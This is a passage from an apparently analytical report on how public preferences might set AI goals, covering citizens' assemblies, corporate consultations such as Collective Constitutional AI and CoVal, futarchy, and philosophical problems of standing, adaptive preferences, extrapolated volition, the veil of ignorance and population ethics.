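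Both figures can be true because people disagree. If 70% of people take the majority's side on every pair, a score that picks the majority's side 75% of the time will predict individual choices correctly 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). The test was also hard, because all three responses were versions of the same popular answer. The core version predicted about as well as the full one, but this doesn't show that pruning is harmless, because a minority's criteria make little difference to how well a score predicts the average person.

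Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a diagnostic tool, and it doesn't set any rules. It works well for diagnosis because anyone who dislikes a criterion can remove it and see whether the ranking of models changes. Removing a written criterion is like changing one number in a utility function, which people can't do with a rulebook.

### Who had the last word?

The projects differ most in how much control participants had over the start and end of the process.

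| Project | Who chose the questions | Who could overrule the result | Did participants approve the final text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants wrote most of the statements, and researchers moderated them | The researchers, and Anthropic for any use in Claude | No, they voted on statements before the researchers merged and reworded them |
| Konya's policy discussions | The researchers | OpenAI, which hadn't agreed to adopt the policies | Yes, in a final vote |
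| Moral graph | The researchers | Any developer who considered using it | There was no rulebook to approve, but 89% called the graph fair |
| OpenAI's Model Spec study | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal reviewers | No |
| CoVal | OpenAI, though participants could add criteria | It set no rules | No |

When participants write the statements themselves, as in Polis, they bring up subjects that a company might not think of, such as accessibility, but their statements tend to be general. OpenAI's prompts produced opinions about specific behaviour, but the company decided which behaviour was open to discussion. The two methods would work well in sequence, with an open round to find the subjects and a second round of concrete cases about the ones that divide people.

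LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) observes that OpenAI kept the final decision in its study, and the same is true of every project in the table. But a company can let participants check its work without giving up any authority. OpenAI lists as a limitation of the study that it didn't show participants the amendments it drew from their answers. Cost can't have been the main obstacle, since Konya's team held its final votes within a budget of about $10,000. OpenAI also persuaded 685 of its participants to return for the CoVal test. It could have shown them the new clause on political content, explained why it refused the tailored kind, and asked what they thought.

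## What part have public bodies had in setting goals for AI?

Companies that consult the public about AI are free to ignore the answers. Consulting people through public bodies could give their preferences more force, because governments can turn those preferences into law. A few governments have asked groups of residents about AI, but mostly about how officials, employers and online platforms should use it, and rarely about what goals a model should have.

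### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who study an issue and make recommendations. Organisers usually hold two lotteries. The first picks thousands of households to invite. Few people accept, and those who do tend to differ from the wider population, so the second lottery picks members from the volunteers within quotas, such as 14 to 16 women on a panel of 30.

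Quotas can give volunteers unequal chances of joining a panel. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates, and a panel of 20 needs ten graduates and ten non-graduates. Each graduate then has a one in eight chance of a place, and each non-graduate has a one in two chance. When many quotas overlap, a careless selection method can leave some volunteers with almost no chance. An algorithm called LEXIMIN uses only panels that meet every quota, and sets the odds of drawing each panel so that the volunteer least likely to be chosen has as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the next least likely volunteer, and so on.

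The assembly's members hear from experts, discuss the issue in small groups with facilitators, draft recommendations and vote on them. Whoever commissions the assembly normally sets its question, known as the remit.

### Snohomish County

In July 2025 the council of Snohomish County, north of Seattle, voted 3–1 to hold an assembly on how the county government should use AI, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Thousands of residents received invitations, and 29 people met over three weekends in spring 2026, as KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* describes. The organisers paid each of them $500 and provided childcare. (They had planned for about 40 members, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives 40 as the number who took part.)

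The members questioned specialists in technology, law and government, and reviewed a list of the AI tools the county already used. They also acted out scenes, such as a caller having a heart attack trying to get help from an AI phone system that was slow to understand. Then they posted draft proposals on the walls and commented on them with sticky notes. One group wanted the county to stop using any system with an audited error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit of about 5%. Neither limit suits every tool, since a 5% error rate might be tolerable in staff training software but alarming in software that advises 911 operators. Still, the members debated a specific number, which people rarely do in surveys about "safe AI".

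The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, covering transparency, accountability, privacy, environmental impacts and human oversight. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the county council recognised the assembly's work in July 2026. Councillors have said they will take the recommendations seriously and consider making them law.

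### Taiwan

In Taiwan, a law soon followed a public assembly on AI. After some smaller workshops on AI in 2023, the digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers in March 2024 to recruit people for an online assembly on AI and the integrity of information. About 450 people, selected to match the population, met by video in groups of around ten. Scam adverts with faked celebrity endorsements were a widespread complaint at the time, and participants strongly supported making large platforms verify who was paying for adverts. In July 2024 the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires this and can make platforms that don't comply share liability for victims' losses.

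That is a much more concrete result than most consultations get. But officials and most voters already wanted action against scams. The assembly may have shaped the law or sped it up, but Taiwan would probably have passed something similar without it.

### Engaged California

In May 2026 California opened a questionnaire about AI and work to everyone in the state through Engaged California, its programme for public deliberation. The questionnaire closed on 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), and small groups then discussed the subject. These groups were meant to reflect the state's workforce, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). Engaged California's *What we heard* puts the total number of participants at more than 2,700, or about one Californian in 15,000.

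The state published its report in October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. None of these is mainly about jobs, although the questionnaire was about work. In a Los Angeles Times article, the programme's director, Jeffery Marino, and one of its designers, Micah Weinberg, had said that deliberation would test views against real trade-offs, such as whether to protect existing jobs or speed up retraining. The announcement of the results includes no account of how participants settled any trade-off.

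Governor Gavin Newsom said the recommendations would help guide policy, and the California Governor's Office (2026) had earlier said they would inform work under his executive order on AI. A few weeks after the report, he released a second set of recommendations, from a panel of four experts. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, these included a state power to shut down dangerous AI systems and a deadline of 48 hours, instead of 15 days, for reporting critical safety incidents. The two lists are compatible, but a legislator could draft a bill much more easily from the second. The public's input could have been more useful if the state had asked people to choose between proposals this specific.

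In Engaged California's first project, held after the Los Angeles fires of 2025, more than 900 participants weighed 19 policy options. Marino and Weinberg say the resulting plan is visibly influencing decisions, including on putting utility lines underground. They helped create the programme, so someone independent should check their claim. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 2103, a bill on the programme, describes a yearly report on what happened after each deliberation, which would make checking easier.

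### Volunteers and recruits in the GM debate

An open invitation attracts people who already care about the subject. Marino told Government Technology that the quality of the findings depends on the state's outreach. Britain's 2003 debate on genetically modified (GM) crops, *GM Nation?*, shows how much participants' views can differ from the wider public's. The organisers held hundreds of open meetings and collected about 37,000 questionnaires, and more than half of the respondents said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. In a representative survey around the same time, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and most of the others took neither side.

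The organisers had also recruited 77 people who weren't already involved in the issue. They met twice, two weeks apart, and looked into the subject in between. They began less hostile than the volunteers. As they learned more, they became more worried about the risks but also more willing to accept some benefits, such as medical ones. The organisers concluded that the wider public wasn't so different from the people at the open meetings, but independent evaluators thought the debate had probably overstated the strength of public opposition.

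In 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape, citing field trials of the crops' effects on wildlife. The developer then abandoned the maize. Most participants got the outcome they wanted, but it's hard to credit the debate.

### Who feels represented?

Recruiting members by lot avoids the worst of this problem, but organisers still have to decide which characteristics to match. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, asked people in the UK to choose which of two invented assembly members would represent them better. The profiles gave seven characteristics, including age, gender, ethnicity and education. In one survey of 1,151 people, the profiles also gave the member's political party for a general assembly and their concern about climate change for a climate assembly.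 In a second survey of 576 people, the profiles gave both for a climate assembly.

Party mattered most in respondents' choices for the general assembly. For the climate assembly, concern about climate change mattered most when party wasn't shown, and second most, after party, when party was shown. Demographics mattered less overall but a lot to some people. For the general assembly, respondents aged 16 to 29 were 21 percentage points less likely to pick someone from a different age group. When respondents to the second survey were asked what else would help, they most often suggested qualities such as listening and openness.

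An assembly needs a realistic range of views, even though someone who wants a member of their own party in it may be hoping for a delegate who won't budge, which would defeat the purpose of deliberation. To see whether ordinary quotas provide that range, Kalayci and colleagues drew 250 panels of 40 people with each of four methods from the 1,151 respondents. They compared each panel's spread of climate concern with that of all the respondents, measuring error as the share of seats that would have to change to make the two match.

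| How the panel was drawn | Average error | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, without quotas | 9.4% | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic quotas | 9.5% | 3.8 |
| Demographic and party quotas | 9.1% | 3.6 |
| Demographic, party and climate-concern quotas | 3.5% | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas didn't bring the panels' spread of views on the topic any closer to the pool's, and party quotas helped very little, even though party and climate concern are moderately correlated. The quotas didn't make the panels worse either, since even a random panel of 40 will always differ from the pool by a few seats. The test only compared panels with the pool they came from, so it missed a bigger problem, which is that the people who volunteer for a real assembly may hold unusual views.

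The Snohomish organisers matched members to the county's demographics. The members included a school worker who was "very against AI" and a software engineer who used it every day, but demographic quotas don't ensure that the balance of opinion matches the county's. An assembly on AI should probably ask volunteers how worried they are about AI and choose members whose answers match the results of a good survey. Volunteers could lie to improve their chances of being chosen, but they would have to know which answer too few others had given.

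### How much power changes hands?

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Aviv Ovadya and his co-authors propose a scale for how much control the public has over decisions about AI. At level 0, an authority such as a company or government decides alone. At level 5, the public also controls when and how it is consulted. They place Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at level 1. The other placements in this section are this report's own, based on their definitions.

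| Level | What the public process does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A company writes its rulebook alone |
| 1 | Gives advice, which the authority interprets | Snohomish, Taiwan, Engaged California, *GM Nation?*, Collective Constitutional AI |
| 2 | Writes complete rules, which take effect unless the authority changes or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance | None of these cases |
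| 3 | Makes a binding decision | None of these cases |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically under agreed conditions | Meta's Oversight Board, for individual posts |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | None of these cases |

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post, shows why a high level isn't enough. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its members aren't a representative sample of any population. The scale also treats a county council and a company alike, although residents can vote the council out. Level 1 is therefore easier to defend for Snohomish County than for OpenAI.

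*Democratic AI is Possible* argues that the case for handing power to the public is stronger when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. By this test, a chatbot's tone wouldn't need an assembly, but its willingness to help burglars might.

### A council to choose constitutions

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 Americans, randomly selected but representative, to choose three model constitutions, or rulebooks for AI models. The federal government would buy only AI models that followed one of them. Council members would train for three months and then serve for two years. Candidate constitutions could come from AI companies, research organisations, or members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal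 agency, would assess the candidates and could recall the council if advances in AI made a constitution inadequate.

This would be roughly level 4, but only for government purchases. A company could ignore the council and give up federal contracts. Frazier expects few companies to do so and thinks large private customers would eventually want the same standard.

Using purchasing power is clever because it doesn't dictate what companies may build. Offering three constitutions also leaves room for disagreement. But Frazier's sketch doesn't specify a voting rule, and unless the rule is proportional, a majority of the members could choose all three. Companies would also have a reason to submit several near-copies of an undemanding constitution, since they need to follow only one of the winners.

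The council could choose only from constitutions that others had submitted. Because a constitution is prose, members would need to see how a model trained on it behaves. Frazier assigns this evaluation to the agency, but somebody would first have to train a model on each serious candidate.

### Voting on values and betting on policies

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a more radical division of labour called futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Citizens would define a measure of national welfare through their elected representatives, and the government would adopt the policies that bettors in betting markets expected to raise it.

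For each proposed policy, traders would buy and sell an asset in two separate markets, with a payout that depends on measured welfare some years later. Trades in the first market would be refunded if the government didn't adopt the policy, and trades in the second would be refunded if it did. If the prices implied welfare of 72 with the policy and 70 without it, the policy would become law. People with better information could profit by correcting the prices, so the forecasts might well be better than a legislature's.

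The prices can still be misleading. If traders think the government will adopt strict AI rules only when it has secret evidence of danger, expected welfare will look low in the market conditional on adoption, even if the rules would help. Hanson's design reduces this problem by having the prices determine the decision.

But futarchy doesn't settle what to measure. Suppose a country of 50 million people considers an AI safety rule, and traders correctly predict that it will cost each person $200 a year and prevent 1,000 deaths a year. That is $10 billion a year, or $10 million per death prevented. The rule passes if the welfare measure values preventing a death at $12 million and fails if it uses $8 million, and the traders' predictions can't help choose between these values.

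A majority could settle one such number by taking the median answer, but majority preferences can cycle again once the measure also includes privacy, inequality and the interests of future generations. Russell's warning about King Midas also applies to anything the measure leaves out. In Norvig's terms, Hanson has found a better way to estimate and maximise expected utility, but he leaves politicians to define the utility.

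### Can a few people decide for everyone?

None of the assemblies described here made binding decisions, but a council like Frazier's would. That matters because small samples are unreliable on close questions. If a county is evenly split, support in a random group of 29 could be off by 18 points in either direction. Large majorities are more reliable. If the members were a true random sample, a proposal that divides the county evenly would get 21 or more of the 29 votes only about 1% of the time. So a small assembly should need a majority of about 70% before its recommendation carries much weight.

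The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if a citizens' assembly's decisions are binding, everyone else has to defer to it blindly. Members change their minds as they learn, so the public, which hasn't heard the same evidence, may no longer agree with them. Ireland dealt with this by following its assembly with a referendum. The assembly, made up of 99 citizens and a chair, recommended allowing abortion, and in 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban by 66% to 34%. It would be absurd to hold a referendum on every clause of an AI model's rulebook, but voters could feasibly decide on a few basic principles.

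### Who sets the question?

Some Snohomish members complained about the narrow remit. One said the facilitators had been "very dismissive" of environmental concerns about data centres, although the final recommendations did include environmental impacts. Another was frustrated to find that the county had already adopted so many AI tools. An assembly that can advise only on how to use a technology may end up endorsing a decision to adopt it that others made.

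AB 2103 would bar outside funders from choosing Engaged California's topics, but a government can also steer a debate away from awkward subjects. A better safeguard would be to let assembly members add a question of their own and require the authority to answer it in public. Automatic triggers would also help. For example, a law could require an assembly whenever a county wanted to use AI in emergency services, so that officials couldn't choose not to hold one.

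### Slow assemblies and fast technology

In Snohomish County, a year passed between the council's vote and the recognition of the assembly's work. Engaged California took five months to go from questionnaire to report. By then, AI agents had attacked governments, banks and private companies, which led Newsom to turn to experts. An assembly that meets only once could not have kept up with these events.

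*Democratic AI is Possible* replies that democratic processes needn't be slow if people invest in better ones, including ones that use AI. That is partly a hope, although Taiwan's assembly shows that the discussion itself can be quick. A more practical answer is to give assemblies the questions that change slowly, such as who should pay when an AI system causes harm, which will still matter after the next model comes out. Deciding whether to release that model next week requires a standing body or an official who can act at once. The assembly could set the standard that the official has to apply.

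### Local votes and global products

A county can decide which software its staff use, but it can't change the software itself. Taiwan's law covers adverts shown in Taiwan. Frazier's council would have more reach because the federal government is a huge customer. If private buyers followed the government's lead, 100 Americans would influence chatbots used in Lagos and Jakarta, whose residents would have no seat on the council.

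The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and Connected by Data, wants to build local assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next round of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The Global Dialogue is a discussion forum, so even if the campaign succeeds, citizens would be advising a body that can't pass laws.

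A global assembly also raises the question of standing, or whose preferences count at all. If it had 100 members allocated by population, about 18 would be Indian, 17 Chinese, four American and one British. Counting everyone equally requires this split, but the governments that host the leading AI companies would be unlikely to let such a body overrule them.

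## Should the public's preferences be the goal at all?

Even an assembly drawn from the whole world would leave out small children, people not yet born and all animals, and its organisers would have decided to exclude them before anyone voted. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who wants an AI system to follow society's values must first choose who counts (standing), how to find out what they want (measurement) and how to combine their views (aggregation).

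Designers can't leave these choices to the system, because it can't count preferences until someone has specified whose to include. Likewise, only men could vote in the Swiss referendums that rejected women's suffrage in national elections in 1959 and approved it in 1971.

### Who has standing?

People who don't use a product often have no say in how it behaves. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. According to a study he cites, programming can change such a car's energy efficiency by 13%, but the people who breathe the air outside don't set the speed. Similarly, a chatbot trained on users' ratings lets a man rate the angry letter it helps him write to his sister, without getting a rating from her.

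Children make up a large share of the people left out, since about a quarter of humanity was under 15 when Baum wrote. Parents can speak for them on many subjects, but not where the generations disagree or where a teenager wants privacy from their parents. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that other people could represent small children and animals. The system would then learn what the representatives believe a child or an animal wants, and those beliefs could be wrong.

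Future people may vastly outnumber us, but we can't ask them what they want. If only living people's preferences count, future people matter only as much as the living care about them, and estimates of how much they care depend heavily on how it is measured. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which the rates at which people discounted future gains and losses ranged from −6% to infinity. At 1% a year, 1,000 deaths two centuries from now count for about as much as 137 deaths today, and at 3% they count for fewer than three.

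Combining preferences is also difficult when animals are included. Farmed chickens outnumber people by about three to one, so giving each animal one vote would let chickens outvote people, but giving animals no vote could be very bad for them. Baum notes that robots already manage livestock on some farms, and a robot that learned its values only from the farm's managers might treat the animals worse than a farmhand who felt sorry for them.

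AI systems would be an even stranger case, since anyone who could copy them could create extra votes. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, in which Baum's institute, GCRI, summarizes a later paper of his, warns that people could also change who is alive to be counted, through fertility policy or even genocide.

Baum rightly concludes that designers who follow society's values still have to make ethical decisions, though he grants that following those values can reduce how much designers impose their own views. If a company publishes its answers to these three questions, its critics can dispute specific answers.

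### Taking people at their word

The simplest reason to follow people's actual preferences is respect. If a retired teacher would rather play bridge than learn Greek, a machine that steers her towards Greek puts its designer's judgement about her life above her own. Harsanyi held that a person's own preferences are the ultimate test of what is good for them.

Another reason is distrust of anyone who claims to know better. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who think they know what people's "real" selves want can ignore what people say and bully them on behalf of those selves. A company whose chatbot advises hundreds of millions of people could do the same through polite advice.

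Conitzer and colleagues also expect practical benefits from seeking input from many different people. It should reduce the chance of missing something important, and more people should accept the resulting system.

Baum points out that these reasons can conflict. If we consult the public because crowds tend to find better answers, we need a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, and the crowd will sometimes fail to meet it. But people's bad answers also count if we consult them because they have a right to a say in what affects them. Someone who defends public preferences on both grounds has to decide which matters more when the public seems to be making a mistake.

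### Wants that shrink to fit

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they're sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster took this as his model of an adaptive preference. The fox really doesn't want the grapes any more, but only because it couldn't reach them.

Amartya Sen found a human example in a 1944 health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, whose position was generally much worse. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about it until they learned from a government programme that they were entitled to better. Norvig put clean water on his list of things that people need and markets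 fail to provide, but a survey in that village before the programme might not have found much demand for it either.

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that an AI system that responds only to preferences may be acting on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. Suppose two equally able students ask a chatbot about careers, and the one from the poorer family mentions only jobs that her relatives have done. A chatbot that only satisfies her request will help to limit her to those jobs.

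But it would be insulting to tell her that she doesn't know what she wants. Other philosophers, including Uma Narayan and Serene Khader, have argued that people who seem to accept their oppression are often making the best bargain available to them, and know it. An outsider who discards their preferences may take away the little control they have.

Both sides could accept a chatbot that mentions medicine and then asks the student again. If her answer changes, her first answer partly reflected what she thought was possible. If it doesn't, we have much less reason to overrule her. So adaptive preferences are a good argument for widening people's options before asking what they want, and a weaker one for deciding on their behalf. But a single conversation won't undo twenty years of low expectations, and information about medical school won't help someone who can't afford to go.

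### Preferences about other people's lives

People also have preferences about what others read, whom they marry and how they pray. In 1970 Sen showed that respecting such preferences whenever everyone shares them can conflict with even minimal personal freedom. His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
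| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy it, but he'd enjoy Prude's discomfort even more.

Suppose each man may choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Prude doesn't want to read it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd does, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by unanimity "Prude" ranks above "Lewd", which completes a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can accept all possible rankings, follow unanimous preferences, give at least two people one private choice each, and always avoid cycles.

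An AI librarian that put unanimity first could never lend Lewd the book, although he is the only one who wants to read it.

One reply is that the two men can agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. Both prefer this to what happens if each does as he likes. But Prude will be tempted to leave the book unopened, and enforcing the deal would invade his privacy, because somebody would have to watch him read.

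Ignoring preferences about other people's lives seems more natural. Lewd then reads the book, Prude doesn't, and the cycle disappears. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for a restriction of this kind, partly because counting what I want for you as well as what you want for yourself lets some people count twice. Harsanyi respected people's own preferences but excluded those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

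Excluding hostile preferences wouldn't remove Sen's problem, since Prude means well. Excluding all preferences about other people would go too far. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that these include a parent's concern for a child and a feminist's commitment to equality. Someone has to judge which preferences are concern and which are meddling, because neither a vote nor a record of people's choices will distinguish them.

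### What people would want if they knew more

Some philosophers keep preferences as the goal but correct them first. Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

The philosopher Peter Railton refined this in 1986 with the story of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, the same man with full and vivid knowledge of his own body and circumstances, who would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Asking what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself wouldn't always work, because someone who knows every street in a city doesn't need a map but would want his ignorant self to carry one.

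In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who worries about superintelligent AI, extended the idea to all of humanity. A machine pursuing *coherent extrapolated volition* would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". It would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky designed this for a machine powerful enough to reshape the world, and he included everyone because he thought the programmers didn't deserve a bigger vote than anyone else.

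Idealising preferences works well for Lonnie's desire for milk, but less well for malicious desires. Gabriel cites Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, including a cruel one. On this view, better information would only make a sadist more effective at being cruel.

People's idealised wishes may not converge either. Two people could hear the same true arguments in a different order and end up with different values, and there may be no fact about which order is right. Full information might not even be possible for one mind. The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that someone who has vividly experienced life as a nun may no longer be able to appreciate a gambler's life the way the gambler does.

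Yudkowsky's design allows for this, because the machine does less where people's wishes diverge. But that means it does little to settle the questions people fight over, just as the public's constitution for Claude left out the statements on which its two groups of voters disagreed.

Baum doubts that more thinking reliably produces better values. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it's wrong to have children and that humanity should therefore die out. Few people start from that position, and most would be alarmed if a machine told them they would hold it after enough reflection. Benatar may be right, or he may have made a mistake that he would catch if he knew more. A designer must also choose whether the imagined people reflect alone or together. Yudkowsky prefers that they reflect together because he hopes this will make them nicer, but Baum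 replies that groups are also prone to groupthink.

Ordinary institutions worry most that nobody can check the result. Doctors often ask relatives what an unconscious patient would want. When researchers put such questions to patients who could still answer for themselves, the relatives had predicted correctly about 68% of the time, according to a 2006 review. That is discouraging for people who know each other well, but researchers could at least measure it. No one can interview humanity after a thousand years of reflection. Berlin's warning therefore applies here, because we would struggle to distinguish a machine that had extrapolated badly, or whose owner had tampered with it, from one that had extrapolated well.

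Smaller corrections are easier to test. A company could predict how people would answer after a weekend with good briefing materials, then run that weekend for a sample of them. If the predictions matched the sample's answers, the company would be justified in trusting its predictions about a weekend's worth of learning.

### Principles that people with different morals can accept

If actual preferences are unreliable and ideal ones can't be checked, an AI system could aim at people's well-being instead. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about the main parts of well-being, such as health, education, autonomy and relationships, than about what is rational to want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also takes human flourishing as AI's purpose. But aiming at well-being doesn't settle how to trade one person's interests against another's. Gabriel also points out that stealing may be in my interest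 even though I'm not entitled to do it.

Gabriel therefore argues that AI should follow moral principles that people can accept for their own different reasons. He starts from what the philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the fact that sensible people go on disagreeing about how to live. Even if researchers found the true moral theory, they couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument alone, so he doesn't want them to look for it and install it in AI.

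Human rights are his leading candidate. A Muslim, a Confucian and a utilitarian can all oppose torture without agreeing on why it's wrong. Rights not to be harmed have wide support, but they give an AI system little guidance on what to do beyond avoiding harm. Rights to food, housing and healthcare would give it goals, but fewer people accept those rights.

Written principles for AI are another place to look for agreement. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review which found that 84 sets of principles had converged on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. However, the people who wrote them meant different things by these words, companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented.

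In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling put more weight on how people arrive at the principles, and propose aligning AI with those that come out of a fair process. They argue that neither a user's intentions nor the formula "helpful, honest and harmless" is enough, because neither justifies what an AI system does to everyone it affects. A defender of preferences can reasonably ask what goes into that process if not people's preferences. Gabriel and Keeling could answer that people in a fair process have to offer reasons that others might accept, so "I want it" isn't enough. Somebody must still decide which processes are fair, and reasonable people disagree about that.

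Voting on principles also mixes two kinds of question. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish moral aggregation, which combines values or moral theories, from social aggregation, which combines the views of several people. They find that work on AI alignment tends to use social aggregation to deal with conflicts between values, often without saying so. Suppose 60% of people put honesty before kindness and 40% put kindness first. A chatbot that follows the majority and always chooses honesty gives kindness no weight, which hardly anyone asked for.

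### A good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think each AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, just as we expect different things from a judge and a friend. They would give up the search for one goal that suits every system. In their view, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general assistant should admit when it is unsure what users want, leave hard personal choices to them, let their values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to help them harm others.

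On this view, preferences are evidence about the goal. When a company asks raters which answer is more helpful, it is using their judgement to teach a model what helpfulness is, not asking which answer they would enjoy. This describes much of RLHF better than the usual term "human preferences", and it explains why some people's answers should count for more on certain questions. If most raters don't recognise an antisemitic trope, a majority vote will teach the model that it's harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people most affected by such harms.

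Their account also allows vetoes. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories. If the goal were immediate enjoyment, adding up users' answers would be a reasonable way to pursue it. But the total leaves out the claim of the people who wrote the stories, which a veto would protect.

But people disagree about roles too. Some think a good assistant should warn a smoker about his health, while others think it should mention the subject only if he asks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the people affected should negotiate these standards, which brings back the problem of combining many views, though on a smaller scale. Agreeing on what an assistant mustn't do should be easier than ranking every possible state of the world. Where people can't agree and their choices don't harm anyone else, they can use different systems.

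Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could follow norms that people *would* agree to when its actions would harm others. This is less ambitious than extrapolating all of humanity's wishes, but it has some of the same weakness, because a company could claim that we would have agreed to almost anything. If the norm is written down, people can at least read it and object.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

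Rawls proposed choosing principles of justice from behind a *veil of ignorance*, where people don't know their own place in society or their own moral beliefs and so can't design the rules to favour themselves. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want AI that is safe and under human control, and perhaps AI that does the most for the worst-off.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested part of this in five studies with 2,508 people. Participants gathered wood in groups where some members had fields full of trees and others had fields with very few. An AI assistant could help by following one of two principles. It could maximise the group's total harvest, which meant working mostly in the dense fields, or it could help the members with sparse fields. Some participants chose the principle before they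 knew which kind of field they had, and others chose afterwards.

Participants behind the veil more often told the assistant to help the worst-off, and more often gave fairness as their reason. Neither their politics nor their attitude to risk adequately explained the choice. They were also more likely to stand by that choice in a later round, when they knew their position and some of them stood to gain by switching. That is encouraging, because people who change their answers once they learn what they stand to lose are poorly suited to writing rules.

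However, a choice between two principles leaves many questions unanswered. Suppose maximising the total gives the four members of a group 50, 40, 10 and 8 logs, and helping the worst-off gives them 40, 30, 16 and 14. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them expects 27 logs under the first principle and 25 under the second. Harsanyi, who also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, would have picked the first if logs measure utility, and Rawls would have picked the second. A third option is to maximise the total once everyone has some minimum. When the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer offered that option to groups choosing rules for dividing income in the 1980s, most groups chose it, and almost none chose Rawls's principle.

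In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers acknowledge that they tested only a harvesting task, and say they want the experiment repeated with other uses of AI and in more regions. The veil of ignorance is also much easier to apply to sharing out help with firewood than to abortion, where people would have to set aside their faith as well as their wealth, and many wouldn't accept a principle they had chosen as if they didn't believe in God.

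The veil of ignorance also requires deciding whose interests count, because a person who might turn out to be a hen would choose very different rules for farm robots than a person who was certain to be human.

### Four populations and no consistent ranking

Some decisions, such as how to allocate fertility treatment or plan climate policy, affect who will exist as well as how well they live. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that nobody should give a machine one exact utility function for high-stakes decisions of this kind. He bases his argument on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Four populations illustrate the simplest one, where a welfare of 100 means a wonderful life and a welfare of 3 means a life barely worth living.

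| Population | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 |
| B | 1 million people at 101 and 99 million at 1 |
| C | 100 million people at 2 |
| D | 100 million people at 3 |

Many people would accept all of these judgements:

- B is at least as good as A, because the original people gain and the extra people have lives worth living.
- C is at least as good as B, because it has the same total welfare, shared equally. (Arrhenius assumes only that this holds for some large enough number of extra people.)
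- D is better than C, because everyone is better off.
- A is at least as good as D, because wonderful lives for a few are at least as good as barely tolerable lives for a crowd.

Together they imply that A is better than itself. A utility function gives each population a single number, so it must violate at least one of them. Adding up welfare violates the last, because the total is 300 million for D and 100 million for A. Averaging welfare violates the first, because the average falls from 100 to 2.

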